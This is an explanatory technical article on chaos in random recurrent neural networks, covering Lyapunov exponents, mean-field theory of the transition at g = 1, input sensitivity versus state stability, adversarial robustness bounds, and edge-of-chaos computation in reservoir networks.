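# Does the order–chaos transition in random recurrent networks predict how sensitive trained recurrent AI agents are to input changes?

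## What do order, chaos and sensitivity mean for a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Physicists and neuroscientists have studied very large recurrent networks with random connection weights, a model that Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018) trace back to 1972 in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*. The model is best known for changing from an ordered phase to a chaotic one as its connections get stronger. In the ordered phase, a tiny disturbance of the hidden state dies out. Above a critical connection strength (g = 1 in the standard model), the network is chaotic and the same disturbance grows exponentially.

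Many trained AI systems are also recurrent, and some of them fail when their input changes by a barely noticeable amount. Chaos is a possible explanation, since small changes to a chaotic system can have large effects. However, the usual measure of chaos covers only one of the senses in which a network that keeps receiving input can be "sensitive".

### The network and the systems built on it

Almost any recurrent network fits the form

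h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = R(h(t)),

where h(t) is the hidden state at step t, u(t) is the input and F is the update rule. The readout R turns the state into an output y(t), such as a motor command or a score for each possible answer. In the plainest version, which Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, use to explain the theory, F multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the input by another, adds a constant, and passes each component through a fixed curve such as tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1.

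Control agents with memory are one family of such systems. Dreamer V3, a reinforcement-learning agent, contains a recurrent model of its surroundings. Young and Pugeault (2024) tested it on simulated balancing and walking tasks in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot controller in *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent network to condense recent measurements into a vector that helps the arm adapt to an unknown load. Agents like these work in a closed loop, where each action changes the environment and the environment supplies the next input.

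State-space language models are recurrent in a more restricted way. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how each layer in Mamba multiplies its old state by a decay matrix and adds a new term. The current token (a word or piece of a word) determines both the matrix and the term. Linear attention works similarly, with a matrix as the state. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several recent language models that alternate recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. In these hybrids, the fixed-size state is only part of the model's memory.

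Looped reasoners apply the same block to an internal state repeatedly before they answer. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that solve Sudoku this way. The puzzle stays fixed while the state changes, so a "step" is a round of computation on the same input.

Finally, some systems feed their own output back as input. A language model does this with every token it writes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses a forecaster that likewise uses its own predictions as inputs to predict further ahead.

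### How a disturbance of the state grows

Take two copies of the same network and feed both the same inputs, but start them from hidden states that differ by a tiny vector δ(0). After one step the difference is very nearly

δ(1) = J(0) δ(0).

The matrix J(0) is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the new state changes with component j of the old one. For the plain network above, it is the recurrent weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the tanh curve at that unit's input. A unit on the flat part of the curve therefore barely responds to small changes in the old state, even if its weights are large.

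The second step multiplies the difference by the next Jacobian, and so on. After T steps,

δ(T) = J(T−1) J(T−2) ··· J(1) J(0) δ(0).

The Jacobians usually differ from step to step, because the state and the input do. What matters in the long run is their average effect, and the Lyapunov exponent λ measures it:

λ = lim (1/T) ln( ‖δ(T)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, δ(0) goes to zero first and T goes to infinity second. An exponent of 0.1 per step means that a small disturbance grows on average by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5 percent, at each step.

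A network with N units has N Lyapunov exponents. The Jacobians stretch and squash a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the long-run growth rate of one axis (Clark, 2026, *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*). Almost any disturbance has some component along the fastest-growing axis, and that component eventually dominates, so "the Lyapunov exponent" without qualification means the largest one.

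When the exponent is negative, small disturbances die out, as in the ordered phase. When it is positive, they grow, and if the network's state stays bounded, its dynamics are chaotic. When the exponent is near zero, disturbances grow or shrink slowly. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) and much of the literature call this the edge of chaos.

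### What the exponent takes for granted

The definition concerns infinitely small disturbances, and it requires shrinking the disturbance to zero before letting the time go to infinity. The units of a tanh network have a bounded range, which limits how far apart the states of two networks can get, so a disturbance of any fixed size must eventually stop growing. If the time limit were taken first, the measured rate could not be positive, even for a chaotic network. Young and Pugeault handled this by starting disturbances at a distance of 0.0001 and rescaling them every 10 steps over a run of 1,000 steps.

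An exponent for infinitesimal disturbances can also be misleading about larger ones. Clark points to networks of spiking neurons that show "stable chaos", in which infinitesimal disturbances shrink but removing a single spike sends the activity down a different path. This is a concern for language models, because the smallest possible change to the text is often replacing one token with another, which is not an infinitesimal disturbance.

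The exponent is also an average over infinite time. A disturbance that grows a thousandfold in ten steps and then slowly fades has a negative exponent, but it could still change what the agent does at step ten.

The last assumption is that the trajectory is typical, meaning that it represents the network's long-run behaviour. A theorem of Oseledets guarantees, under mild conditions, that the limit exists and is the same for all typical trajectories. For networks driven by inputs, Vogt and colleagues use a theory that assumes the inputs come from a fixed statistical distribution. Both copies of the network receive the same input, and researchers call the resulting exponent a conditional Lyapunov exponent. Someone choosing inputs to cause an error has no reason to choose typical ones.

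A finite-time Lyapunov exponent drops two of these assumptions, infinite time and typical trajectories. Fix a starting point and a number of steps T, multiply the T Jacobians together, and find the largest factor σ by which the product can stretch any vector (its largest singular value). The finite-time exponent is

λ(T) = (1/T) ln σ.

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed this exponent for classifiers without recurrence, treating layers as time steps. Unlike the long-run exponent, the finite-time exponent depends on the starting input. Its average over inputs can be zero even when it is large and positive for some of them. Like the long-run exponent, it describes only very small disturbances.

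It also depends heavily on T. In the Sudoku models of Krishna and colleagues, the Jacobian could stretch disturbances in some direction at every state they examined. At states where the model had long since solved the puzzle, the stretch was typically about 27-fold in one step, which would make those states look highly unstable. But in the attention version of the model, disturbances along that same direction at a solved state disappeared within 16 steps.

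### One unit by hand

The simplest recurrent network has one unit and no curve:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + u(t).

Its Jacobian is just the number a, so a disturbance is multiplied by a at every step and the exponent is ln a. Starting from a disturbance of 0.01, with the same inputs to both copies:

| Step | Disturbance, a = 0.9 | Disturbance, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0161 |
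| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.0259 |
| 15 | 0.0021 | 0.0418 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.0673 |

The exponents are about −0.105 and +0.095. After 20 steps, the first disturbance has shrunk to an eighth of its size and the second has grown nearly sevenfold. Because the unit is linear and the multiplier constant, the finite-time exponent equals the long-run one, and the size of the disturbance doesn't affect its growth rate. The unit with a = 1.1 is unstable but not chaotic, because nothing keeps its state bounded and the difference between the copies grows without limit.

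### When the input changes

Now start both copies from the same hidden state and change the input instead. Each step's change enters the state through a second matrix of derivatives, B(s), which gives the effect of the input at step s on the next state. The later Jacobians then carry it forward. Adding up the contributions gives, for small changes,

δ(T) = Σ J(T−1) ··· J(s+1) B(s) δu(s), summed over s = 0, 1, …, T−1.

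A change to the last input passes through no Jacobians, and a change to the first passes through T−1 of them. A disturbance of the initial state enters once and passes through all T. Input changes can enter at every step, before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

Adding 0.01 to the input of the one-unit network at each of the 20 steps moves its final state 0.573 from the undisturbed value when a = 1.1, and 0.088 when a = 0.9. The stable unit's shift of 0.088 is larger than the 0.067 that the unstable unit (a = 1.1) reached after a single disturbance of its state. If the change to the input continues forever, the stable unit's shift settles at 0.1, ten times the change at each step.

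The exponent does not depend on B, so multiplying the stable unit's input weight by 50 makes each of these input effects 50 times larger but leaves the exponent at −0.105. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves a general version of this for a network in which each step multiplies differences by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1, and the input matrix has size at most M. The effect of the initial state after t steps is at most ρ^t, whereas the effect of an input change is at most M times a power of ρ that depends on how long ago the change happened. The paper calls these "different stability questions". Summing the input bound over all steps gives M/(1−ρ), which can be large even for a stable network if M is large or ρ is close to 1.

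B can also include more than an input weight. In Mamba, the token sets the decay matrix, so changing the token changes how much of the old state remains, and the size of the effect depends on what the old state contained.

Feeding outputs back into the network makes the total effect of input changes harder to calculate, because a changed output becomes a changed input at later steps. Anand and Pappas derived this effect exactly for a simplified linear version of their forecaster. One set of matrices carries the original input changes forward, and a separate closed-loop matrix, which includes the feedback, carries the resulting error through the forecast. If the closed-loop matrix is unstable, their bound on the error grows exponentially with forecast length, even if the network without feedback is stable.

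### From a shifted output to a different decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change deliberately chosen to make a model's output wrong, usually within a stated limit on its size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that these changes take fairly little computation to find, but that random changes rarely have the same effect unless they are large. For recurrent networks, the idea goes back at least to *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which used the model's Jacobian to find such changes.

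The worst-case gain is the largest factor by which an allowed input change can be amplified in the output over a given time. For a linear network, it can be computed exactly. Anand and Pappas show that it is the largest singular value of the matrix that maps the whole input sequence to the whole forecast, and that the corresponding singular vector is an adversary's best attack. The same calculation works locally for a nonlinear network. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) place the derivatives of the state with respect to each past input side by side in one matrix. They use it to count how many independent input directions the state can retain, but its largest singular value is also the worst-case gain from inputs to state for very small changes.

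The gain depends on which input changes the adversary is allowed to make. Suppose the one-unit network's output is its state at step 20. If the adversary may change every input by up to some amount, the gain relative to that amount is 8.8 for a = 0.9 and 57 for a = 1.1. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the sequence of changes, the gains are 2.3 and 14.5. Other limits are possible, and Anand and Pappas argue that a real attacker worries less about the size of the changes than about setting off an alarm.

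A large shift in the output may still leave the decision unchanged. The decision margin is how far the output can move before the decision changes. For a classifier, it comes from the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Brau and colleagues build their tutorial on the relation between this margin and the worst-case gain. Dividing the margin by the gain, with a constant that depends on how distance is measured, gives a radius within which no input change can alter the decision. This guarantee holds whether or not the decision was right. It also requires a reasonably tight upper bound on the gain. Multiplying together the bounds for individual layers takes little computation, but typically gives a bound that is far too high. In a recurrent network every time step counts as another layer, so the overestimate compounds.

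Suppose the one-unit network decides "yes" if its final state is above zero. If the stable unit, with a = 0.9, would have ended at 0.08, its safe radius is 0.08/8.8, or about 0.009 per step, so lowering every input by 0.01 changes the "yes" to a "no". If the unstable unit would have ended at 1, its safe radius is 1/57, or about 0.017 per step, so the same attack does not change its decision.

Some engineers already design for the two properties separately. Schulze and colleagues require their robot's recurrent network to be contracting, which they define to mean that copies started from different states converge exponentially whenever they receive the same input. They also limit the ratio of the total change in the output to the total change in the input, because contraction "does not itself quantify sensitivity to different inputs". They note that the two conditions together still do not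 guarantee that the robot is stable once its actions feed back into its measurements.

For any recurrent system, we can therefore ask both whether a disturbance of its state grows and whether an input change within the allowed limit can alter its decision.

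## Why does a random network become chaotic at a critical coupling strength?

Physicists can calculate, without a simulation, how fast a small disturbance of the state grows in one kind of recurrent network. Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers introduced this network in 1988. It performs no task, receives no input and learns nothing. Its weights are random numbers, and the coupling strength g sets their typical size. In this standard model, chaos begins at g = 1.

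Much of the later work on the edge of chaos in neuroscience and machine learning starts from this result. Whether it applies to a trained network depends on the assumptions used to derive the critical coupling strength of 1.

### A leaky network with random weights

The network has N units. The state of unit i is a number h_i, which changes continuously in time:

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j).

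The first term is a leak. Without input from the other units, h_i would decay toward zero by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time. The second term is the input from the rest of the network, where the weight J_ij multiplies unit j's output, tanh(h_j). Because time is continuous here, Lyapunov exponents are rates per unit of time rather than per step.

Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, so the weight from unit j to unit i is unrelated to the weight from i to j. The weights then stay fixed. Dividing by N keeps a unit's total input about the same size however many units there are, because a sum of N independent terms has N times the variance of one term. Crisanti and Sompolinsky put g inside the tanh and give the weights a variance of 1/N, which is the same network with its variables rescaled.

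### Why silence becomes unstable

If every h_i is zero, nothing happens. To find out whether this silent state is stable, give it a tiny disturbance δ. Near zero the tanh curve is a straight line with slope 1, so the disturbance obeys

dδ/dt = (−I + J) δ,

where I is the identity matrix. What happens next depends on the eigenvalues of J, the numbers by which J multiplies vectors pointing in certain special directions. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue μ grows or shrinks at the rate Re μ − 1, where Re μ is the real part of μ. (The imaginary part makes it oscillate.)

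According to the circular law, a theorem about large random matrices, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix spread evenly over a disk in the complex plane as N goes to infinity. The disk is centred on zero and has radius g. The rightmost eigenvalue therefore has real part g, and the fastest growth rate is g − 1, which is the Lyapunov exponent of the silent state. This exponent becomes positive when g exceeds 1, because the strongest amplification by the weights then outweighs the leak.

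At g = 0.5 the exponent is −0.5, so a disturbance of 0.01 along the slowest-fading direction shrinks to 0.006 after one unit of time, 0.0008 after five and 0.00007 after ten.

Below the transition at g = 1, all disturbances eventually die out, but some grow first. The symmetric part of J, which is the average of J and its transpose, determines how fast a disturbance's length initially changes. Its largest eigenvalue in a large network is √2 g, so the fastest initial growth rate is √2 g − 1, which is positive for g above about 0.71. At g = 0.9, the exponent is −0.1, but the length of the fastest-growing disturbance initially increases at a rate of 0.27.

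An unstable silent state also doesn't have to lead to chaos, because the network could settle into a fixed pattern of activity or repeat a cycle. Crisanti and Sompolinsky point out that if the weights were symmetric (J_ij = J_ji), the network would always settle into a fixed pattern, because its activity would keep lowering an energy function until it reached a minimum. Ruling out fixed patterns and cycles for independent weights requires a theory of the active network.

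### One unit in place of N

Mean-field theory replaces the whole network with one typical unit. The total input to unit i,

η_i(t) = Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j(t)),

is a sum of very many small terms with random signs. If the weights were unrelated to the activities they multiply, the central limit theorem would make this sum Gaussian. They are not quite unrelated, because unit i influences the other units and they influence it in return. Clark deals with this by adding one new unit to an existing network. The new unit's weights have nothing to do with the activity that was there before it, and the echo of its own influence that comes back to it is of order 1/√N, so it vanishes in a large network.

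The typical unit then obeys

dh/dt = −h + η(t),

where η(t) is Gaussian noise. Nothing in the real network is random over time. The "noise" stands in for the combined activity of all the other units.

This noise must have the right statistics, since it comes from units just like the one receiving it. Writing ⟨·⟩ for an average, the condition is

⟨η(t) η(t+τ)⟩ = g² ⟨tanh h(t) tanh h(t+τ)⟩.

The left side describes the noise that a unit receives at two times separated by τ, and the right side describes the activity that such units send out. Physicists call a condition like this self-consistent because the noise must cause activity that produces the same kind of noise.

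It is easiest to solve for the autocorrelation Δ(τ) = ⟨h(t) h(t+τ)⟩, which measures how closely a unit's state resembles its own state τ later. At τ = 0 it is just the variance of h. Combining the two equations above gives

d²Δ/dτ² = Δ − g² C(Δ),

where C(Δ) is the average product of tanh h at the two times. For Gaussian variables, this average depends only on Δ(τ) and Δ(0).

The equation has the same form as Newton's law for a ball rolling without friction on a hilly track, where Δ is the ball's position, τ is time, and the right-hand side is the force. The ball starts at rest at Δ(0) because the autocorrelation is the same forwards and backwards in time, so its slope is zero at τ = 0. The shape of the track depends on g and on the starting point Δ(0).

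For g below 1 the only acceptable solution is Δ = 0, which is silence. For g above 1, the track can have a hill at Δ = 0 with a valley beside it, and the ball can do several things:

- It can sit at the bottom of the valley. Δ is then constant, and the network is frozen in a fixed pattern.
- It can roll back and forth forever. Δ is then periodic, and the network repeats a cycle.
- It can start at exactly the height of the hilltop, roll through the valley and creep up toward the top without ever arriving. Δ then falls to zero, so a unit's activity now is unrelated to its activity long afterwards.

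All of these satisfy the mean-field equation when g is above 1. The last, a decaying autocorrelation, looks like chaos but doesn't prove that small disturbances grow.

### Two copies of the network

To measure growth, take two copies of the network with the same weights and slightly different states. In a large network, the average squared distance between them follows an equation of its own. Suppose that the distance grows as e^(λt). The equation then becomes

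−ψ″(τ) + [1 − g² D(τ)] ψ(τ) = E ψ(τ), with E = 1 − (1 + λ)².

Here ψ describes how far the correlation between the two copies falls short of the correlation within one copy. D(τ) is the average product of a unit's tanh slopes at two times separated by τ.

Physicists know this equation well, because it is the Schrödinger equation for a particle in one dimension, with E as the particle's energy. The lowest possible energy E₀, known as the ground-state energy, gives the fastest growth:

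λ = −1 + √(1 − E₀).

In the silent state every slope is 1, so the term in brackets is the constant 1 − g². The lowest energy is then also 1 − g², which gives λ = g − 1, in agreement with the circular law.

In the state with the decaying autocorrelation, the derivative of Δ(τ) satisfies the equation with E = 0. This derivative changes sign at τ = 0, because Δ rises up to that point and falls after it. A ground state in a problem like this never changes sign, so some other solution must have a lower energy. E₀ is therefore negative and λ is positive, which shows without numerical work that the network is chaotic at every g above 1.

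Crisanti and Sompolinsky used the same equation to show that frozen patterns and cycles are both unstable above g = 1, so a large network settles only into the chaotic state. Individual trajectories in that state diverge from each other, but its statistics are stable.

### How fast disturbances grow

Just above the transition, Crisanti and Sompolinsky found that

λ ≈ (g − 1)²/2.

The formula gives an exponent of 0.02 per unit of time at g = 1.2, one of the values at which Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) simulated the model in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*. This figure is rough, because the next term in the formula is of order (g − 1)³, or 0.008. At this rate, a disturbance of 0.01 takes about 115 units of time to reach 0.1. At g = 0.8, which is equally far below the transition, the exponent is −0.2, so a disturbance shrinks tenfold in less than 12 units of time,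 about ten times as fast as it grows at g = 1.2.

Once the silent state becomes unstable, the units become active, and the variance of their states is about g − 1. Active units respond less to changes in their input because they sit on flatter parts of the tanh curve. Near the transition, this weaker response almost exactly cancels the effect of the extra coupling.

Activity near the transition is also slow. At g = 1.2, the autocorrelation fades over roughly 9 time units, from the approximation √3/(g − 1). A small disturbance takes about 50 time units to grow by a factor of e, so each network unit's activity changes almost completely several times before the disturbance triples.

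For very large g, the exponent grows only as the logarithm of g, with a coefficient of about 1.4. Most units are at the flat ends of the tanh curve most of the time, and respond to small changes only while they briefly cross from one end to the other. In simulations of networks with 1,000 units, Engelken and colleagues found linear, quadratic and logarithmic growth in the expected ranges of g. They add that the logarithmic growth holds only if N goes to infinity before g does.

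Recurrent networks in machine learning usually update in steps. The simplest version has no leak:

h_i(t+1) = Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j(t)).

Here the Schrödinger equation is unnecessary. At each step, the tanh slopes scale the components of the disturbance and the random weights then mix them, so its squared length changes by an average factor of g² ⟨φ′(h)²⟩, where φ′(h) is the slope of tanh at h. The exponent per step is therefore

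λ = ln( g √⟨φ′(h)²⟩ ),

a formula that Clark traces to work published in 1992. In the silent state the slopes are all 1 and the exponent is ln g, so at g = 0.5 a disturbance along the slowest-fading direction halves at every step. At g = 2, solving the self-consistency condition numerically gives a variance of about 2.1 for h and a mean squared slope of about 0.34. The squared length then grows by a factor of 4 × 0.34, or 1.36, and the exponent is about 0.15, which means that a disturbance grows by some 17 percent per step. If the units did not saturate, it would double.

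### The other exponents

The argument so far gives only the largest of the network's N Lyapunov exponents. In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers named the "evaluation of the whole distribution of Lyapunov exponents" as an open problem. The full set, or spectrum, shows how many independent directions are unstable and how strongly the others contract.

Engelken and colleagues computed it numerically by following a set of tiny, mutually perpendicular disturbances along a simulated trajectory and recording how much each one stretched or shrank. They made the disturbances perpendicular again at regular intervals, because otherwise all of them would have turned toward the fastest-growing direction.

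When they plotted the exponents in order against their rank divided by N, the curves for networks of different sizes coincided. A network with twice as many units therefore has about twice as many growing directions. Physicists call this extensive chaos. One would expect it in a large system of many weakly interacting parts, such as a turbulent fluid, where adding another region of fluid adds more instabilities. It is less obvious in a network where every unit is connected to every other.

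The sum of the positive exponents and the dimension of the attractor also grow in proportion to N. The sum estimates how quickly initially undetectable differences between starting states become detectable. The attractor is the set of states among which the network moves once it has settled down. We can estimate its dimension by adding the exponents from the largest downward and counting how many it takes for the total to fall to zero. A small volume with that many dimensions keeps its size on average, because growth in some directions balances contraction in others.

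In the continuous-time network, the dimension never reaches a tenth of N, so a chaotic network of 1,000 units moves within a set of fewer than 100 dimensions. One reason is the leak, which pulls every unit toward zero at a rate of 1. Because no unit connects to itself, the weights don't change the average of the N exponents, which is −1 at every g. A minority of growing directions can offset only a small part of that contraction. Another reason is saturation. As g increases, the largest exponent keeps rising, but more units sit on the flat ends of the curve and eventually fewer directions grow, so the dimension peaks and then slowly declines.

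The direction of fastest growth involves about N/3 units at any moment, by a standard measure of how widely a vector spreads over its components. The units involved change over time.

Updating a network in discrete steps changes its spectrum considerably. Engelken and colleagues found that longer time steps increase the number of positive exponents and the dimension, and make the most negative exponents far more negative. They warn that a chaotic network updated in discrete steps is fundamentally different from its continuous-time counterpart. The figure of one tenth therefore does not apply to the discrete-time networks used in machine learning.

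Clark solved the 1988 problem in October 2026 by deriving the full spectrum for large N. Clark first multiplies every Jacobian by the same factor, which lowers every exponent by s. The directions that now shrink are those whose original exponents were below s, so counting them for each value of s gives the whole distribution. To count them, Clark gives the system a small kick at one moment and looks for the only response that fades in both the past and the future, where the shrinking part of the kick runs forward in time and the growing part runs backward. Averaged over all possible kicks, the share that runs forward equals the share of shrinking directions. The problem then reduces to a single typical unit, much as in the older theory.

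The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working alone for 100 minutes, produced the first version of the derivation, which Clark had thought intractable. Clark then found a simpler derivation with help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The result agrees closely with simulations of a 4,096-unit network at g = 3 and g = 5. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, because it assumes that two limits can be interchanged.

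Even in the chaotic phase, disturbances shrink on average along most directions. How soon a disturbance becomes noticeable therefore depends on how much of it lies along the directions in which disturbances grow.

### Other curves and other weights

The gentle start of chaos at g = 1 is partly a product of the tanh curve. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, replaced it with

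φ(x) = tanh x + ε tanh³ x.

The slope at zero is still 1, so silence still becomes unstable at g = 1. But when ε is above 1/3, the curve gets steeper away from zero. Active units then amplify small changes more than quiet ones do, and chaotic activity can sustain itself at couplings too weak to destabilise silence. With ε = 1, chaos appears abruptly at g ≈ 0.866, and its exponent starts positive instead of rising from zero. Between 0.866 and 1, a large network can be either silent or chaotic, depending on its initial state.

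Pazó demonstrated this at g = 0.92 with a 4,000-unit network. He let the network run in its chaotic state, scaled down its activity at one moment, and then let it continue. The chaos resumed if slightly more than 22.88 percent of the original variance remained, and the activity died out if slightly less did. The silent state at this g has an exponent of −0.08, so sufficiently small disturbances of it fade, but a large one can start permanent chaos.

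The onset of chaos is more robust to changes in how the units connect. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (Kadmon and Sompolinsky, 2015) studies circuits closer to those in the brain, with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations and many missing connections, and finds the same kind of onset as in the original model. However, if a unit's output rises sharply enough at its firing threshold, the transition disappears in large networks, which are then chaotic even when the coupling is weak.

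The transition also depends on how the weights are distributed. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* replaces the Gaussian with distributions in which very large weights are much more common, as they are in measurements of real brains. A parameter α controls how common they are, with α = 2 giving the Gaussian and smaller values giving heavier tails. When the tails are heavier than Gaussian, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix no longer fit inside a disk of fixed size. Larger and larger weights appear as the network grows, and an infinite network with tanh units is chaotic however small g is.

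A finite network does have a transition, but its location depends on N. For α below 2, the paper derives a critical g that falls in proportion to 1/(ln N)^(1/α). With α = 1, increasing N from a thousand to about a million halves the critical g. The derivation assumes for simplicity that the weights are redrawn at every step. In simulations with fixed weights, each network had a sharp transition at its own value of g, and these values clustered around the calculated one.

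Above the transition, the largest exponent rises more slowly when the tails are heavier, so the network stays near the edge of chaos over a wider range of g. Its attractor also has fewer dimensions. For α below 1, the network can leave the near-chaotic range and become stable again as g increases further. The typical size of the weights in such a network is not enough to determine which phase it is in.

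### Assumptions behind the transition at g = 1

The derivation relies on four conditions, and trained agents typically violate most of them.

- The weights are independent. Both the circular law and the Gaussian noise depend on this. Symmetric weights, whose individual values can have exactly the same Gaussian distribution, never produce chaos in the continuous-time network. Training adjusts the weights in relation to each other, so even if their overall size stays the same, g may no longer determine the phase.
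- The network is very large. In one 1,000-unit network, Pazó found that silence lost its stability at g = 1.006. Chaos began only at a somewhat higher value, after a range of g in which the activity was periodic. Other draws of the weights put these thresholds elsewhere.
- There is no input. The mean-field equations describe a network that produces all of its own activity. Input moves the units to other parts of the tanh curve and so changes the slopes on which the exponent depends. Engelken and colleagues found that strong, fluctuating input can suppress the chaos altogether.
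- The trajectory is typical. Like any Lyapunov exponent, the one derived here describes long-run behaviour, and the temporary growth at g = 0.9 shows how different a short stretch can be.

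## What does the edge of chaos predict about computation and training?

Near the transition between order and chaos, a disturbance in a random network grows or dies out slowly. Since the 1980s, some researchers have suspected that this helps networks at the edge of chaos compute well. The idea has a mixed record of predicting which networks compute well. It has been better at predicting which ones people can train and which they can simulate quickly.

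### From cellular automata to recurrent networks

The idea grew out of work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in one of a few states, and every cell updates its state at each step by a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. Legenstein and Maass recount in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?* that Christopher Langton asked in 1990 when such a system could transmit, store and modify information. Langton sorted the rules by the fraction of entries in the rule table that do not lead to a designated resting state. Low values gave ordered patterns, and the most intricate behaviour appeared where order changed to chaos.

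Norman Packard had already tried a more direct test in 1988, using simulated evolution to find rules for a simple task. The task was for every cell to end in state 1 if more than half of them started there, and in state 0 otherwise. Most of the evolved rules had values near 0.23 or 0.83, where the transitions lie for two-state automata. But when Melanie Mitchell and colleagues ran similar simulations in 1993, their rules clustered near 0.5, well away from both transitions. They argued that the best value depends on the task. Packard's task treats ones and zeros alike, so a good rule should too, which puts its value near 0.5.

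These automata received their whole input at the start. In *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004) asked the same question about random recurrent networks that receive new input at every step. They reported that these networks could perform complex computations on time series only near the boundary between order and chaos.

### Separating inputs and forgetting differences

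Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein tested a more general version of these networks in *At the Edge of Chaos*. Each unit is either on or off, so the smallest possible disturbance is one flipped unit. Each unit receives signals from K randomly chosen units through random weights, plus a random binary input that all units share. A flipped unit therefore feeds into K others on average. If each of those has more than a 1/K chance of flipping as a result, the disturbance spreads and the network is chaotic. If the chance is smaller, the disturbance dies out.

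The experiment kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear readout, an approach called reservoir computing. In the task, delayed parity, the readout had to report whether an odd number of three consecutive inputs from some steps earlier were high. A linear readout can't compute parity from the three inputs alone, so the network had to remember them and combine them nonlinearly. Natschläger and colleagues scored each network by the mutual information between its answers and the correct ones on test data, summed over all delays. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the network's answers reveal about the correct ones. Scores were highest near the critical line, both for parity and for randomly chosen functions of the last five inputs.

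They also tried moving networks to the edge of chaos. Each unit estimated its own chance of flipping and scaled its incoming weights down if that chance was above 1/K, or up if it was below. After this adjustment, networks that started deep in the ordered or chaotic phase scored as well as networks tuned to the critical line in advance.

Legenstein and Maass explain the result as a trade-off between separation and fading memory. Separation means that different input histories leave the network in different states, which a readout needs to respond to them differently. Fading memory means that the network's state depends only on recent inputs and not on where it started. In a strongly ordered network, the effect of the starting state dies out, but the effects of the inputs soon do too. In a chaotic network, almost any difference leads to a different state, including differences in the starting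 state that are unrelated to the input, so the readout has trouble recovering the input from the state.

Natschläger and colleagues turned this trade-off into a number. They ran two copies of a network on input sequences that differed at a tenth of the steps, and calculated the distance s* at which the copies settled. From this they subtracted two other distances:

network-mediated separation = s* − f* − i*.

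Here f* is the distance that remains between copies with different starting states but identical inputs, which is zero in the ordered phase. The term i* is the separation that the latest input alone causes. The remainder is the effect of earlier input changes on the present state, and it peaks very close to the critical line.

This quantity is a form of input sensitivity. Parity requires it because flipping any one of the three inputs changes the correct answer. There is therefore little reason to expect networks at the edge of chaos to resist small input changes in general. At best, they react to changes in the recent input without also reacting to everything else.

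### Tasks that are easier away from the edge

Legenstein and Maass repeated the test on circuits of simulated spiking neurons. They tested 90 combinations of connection reach and strength, and trained readouts to classify spike patterns with randomly jittered timing. To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, they moved a single input spike by half a millisecond or more and tracked the resulting difference in state. The line where the exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance.

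Even so, they called the edge "an unsatisfactory tool" for predicting performance. The edge is a line in parameter space, so it cannot mark out a whole region of good parameters, and it doesn't explain why some circuits do well. The best region also differed between kinds of task. They reached a similar conclusion in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models* (2007), where the edge predicted the best parameter values quite well but did not predict how circuits perform at other values.

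Their proposed replacement scores useful and harmful sensitivity separately. The first score is the number of linearly independent states the circuit produces in response to 500 different spike patterns. A high count is good because it lets the readout distinguish more patterns. The second is the same count for 500 jittered versions of only four patterns, where a lower count is better because the jitter is noise. After rescaling, the difference between the two scores predicted performance well across the whole map. The second score is closer to a measure of robustness than the exponent is, but it uses random jitter and ignores how far the state moves.

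Most simulations supporting the idea that reservoirs compute best at the edge of chaos used tanh or similar units. In *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019), Carroll simulated several kinds of reservoir and found that performance at the edge was sometimes the best and sometimes poor. In *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (2020), Carroll investigated why, using 100-unit reservoirs whose units follow cubic polynomials. These units don't saturate, so the reservoir's state grows without bound when it becomes unstable. Carroll therefore prefers the term "edge of stability".

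In one test, the reservoir received one variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, and the readout had to reproduce another. The error was smallest right at the edge for some parameters, but for others it grew as the reservoir approached the edge, because the reservoir's slowly fading dynamics made its signals more complicated than the Lorenz system's. The reservoir's state was then no longer a reliable function of the Lorenz system's state.

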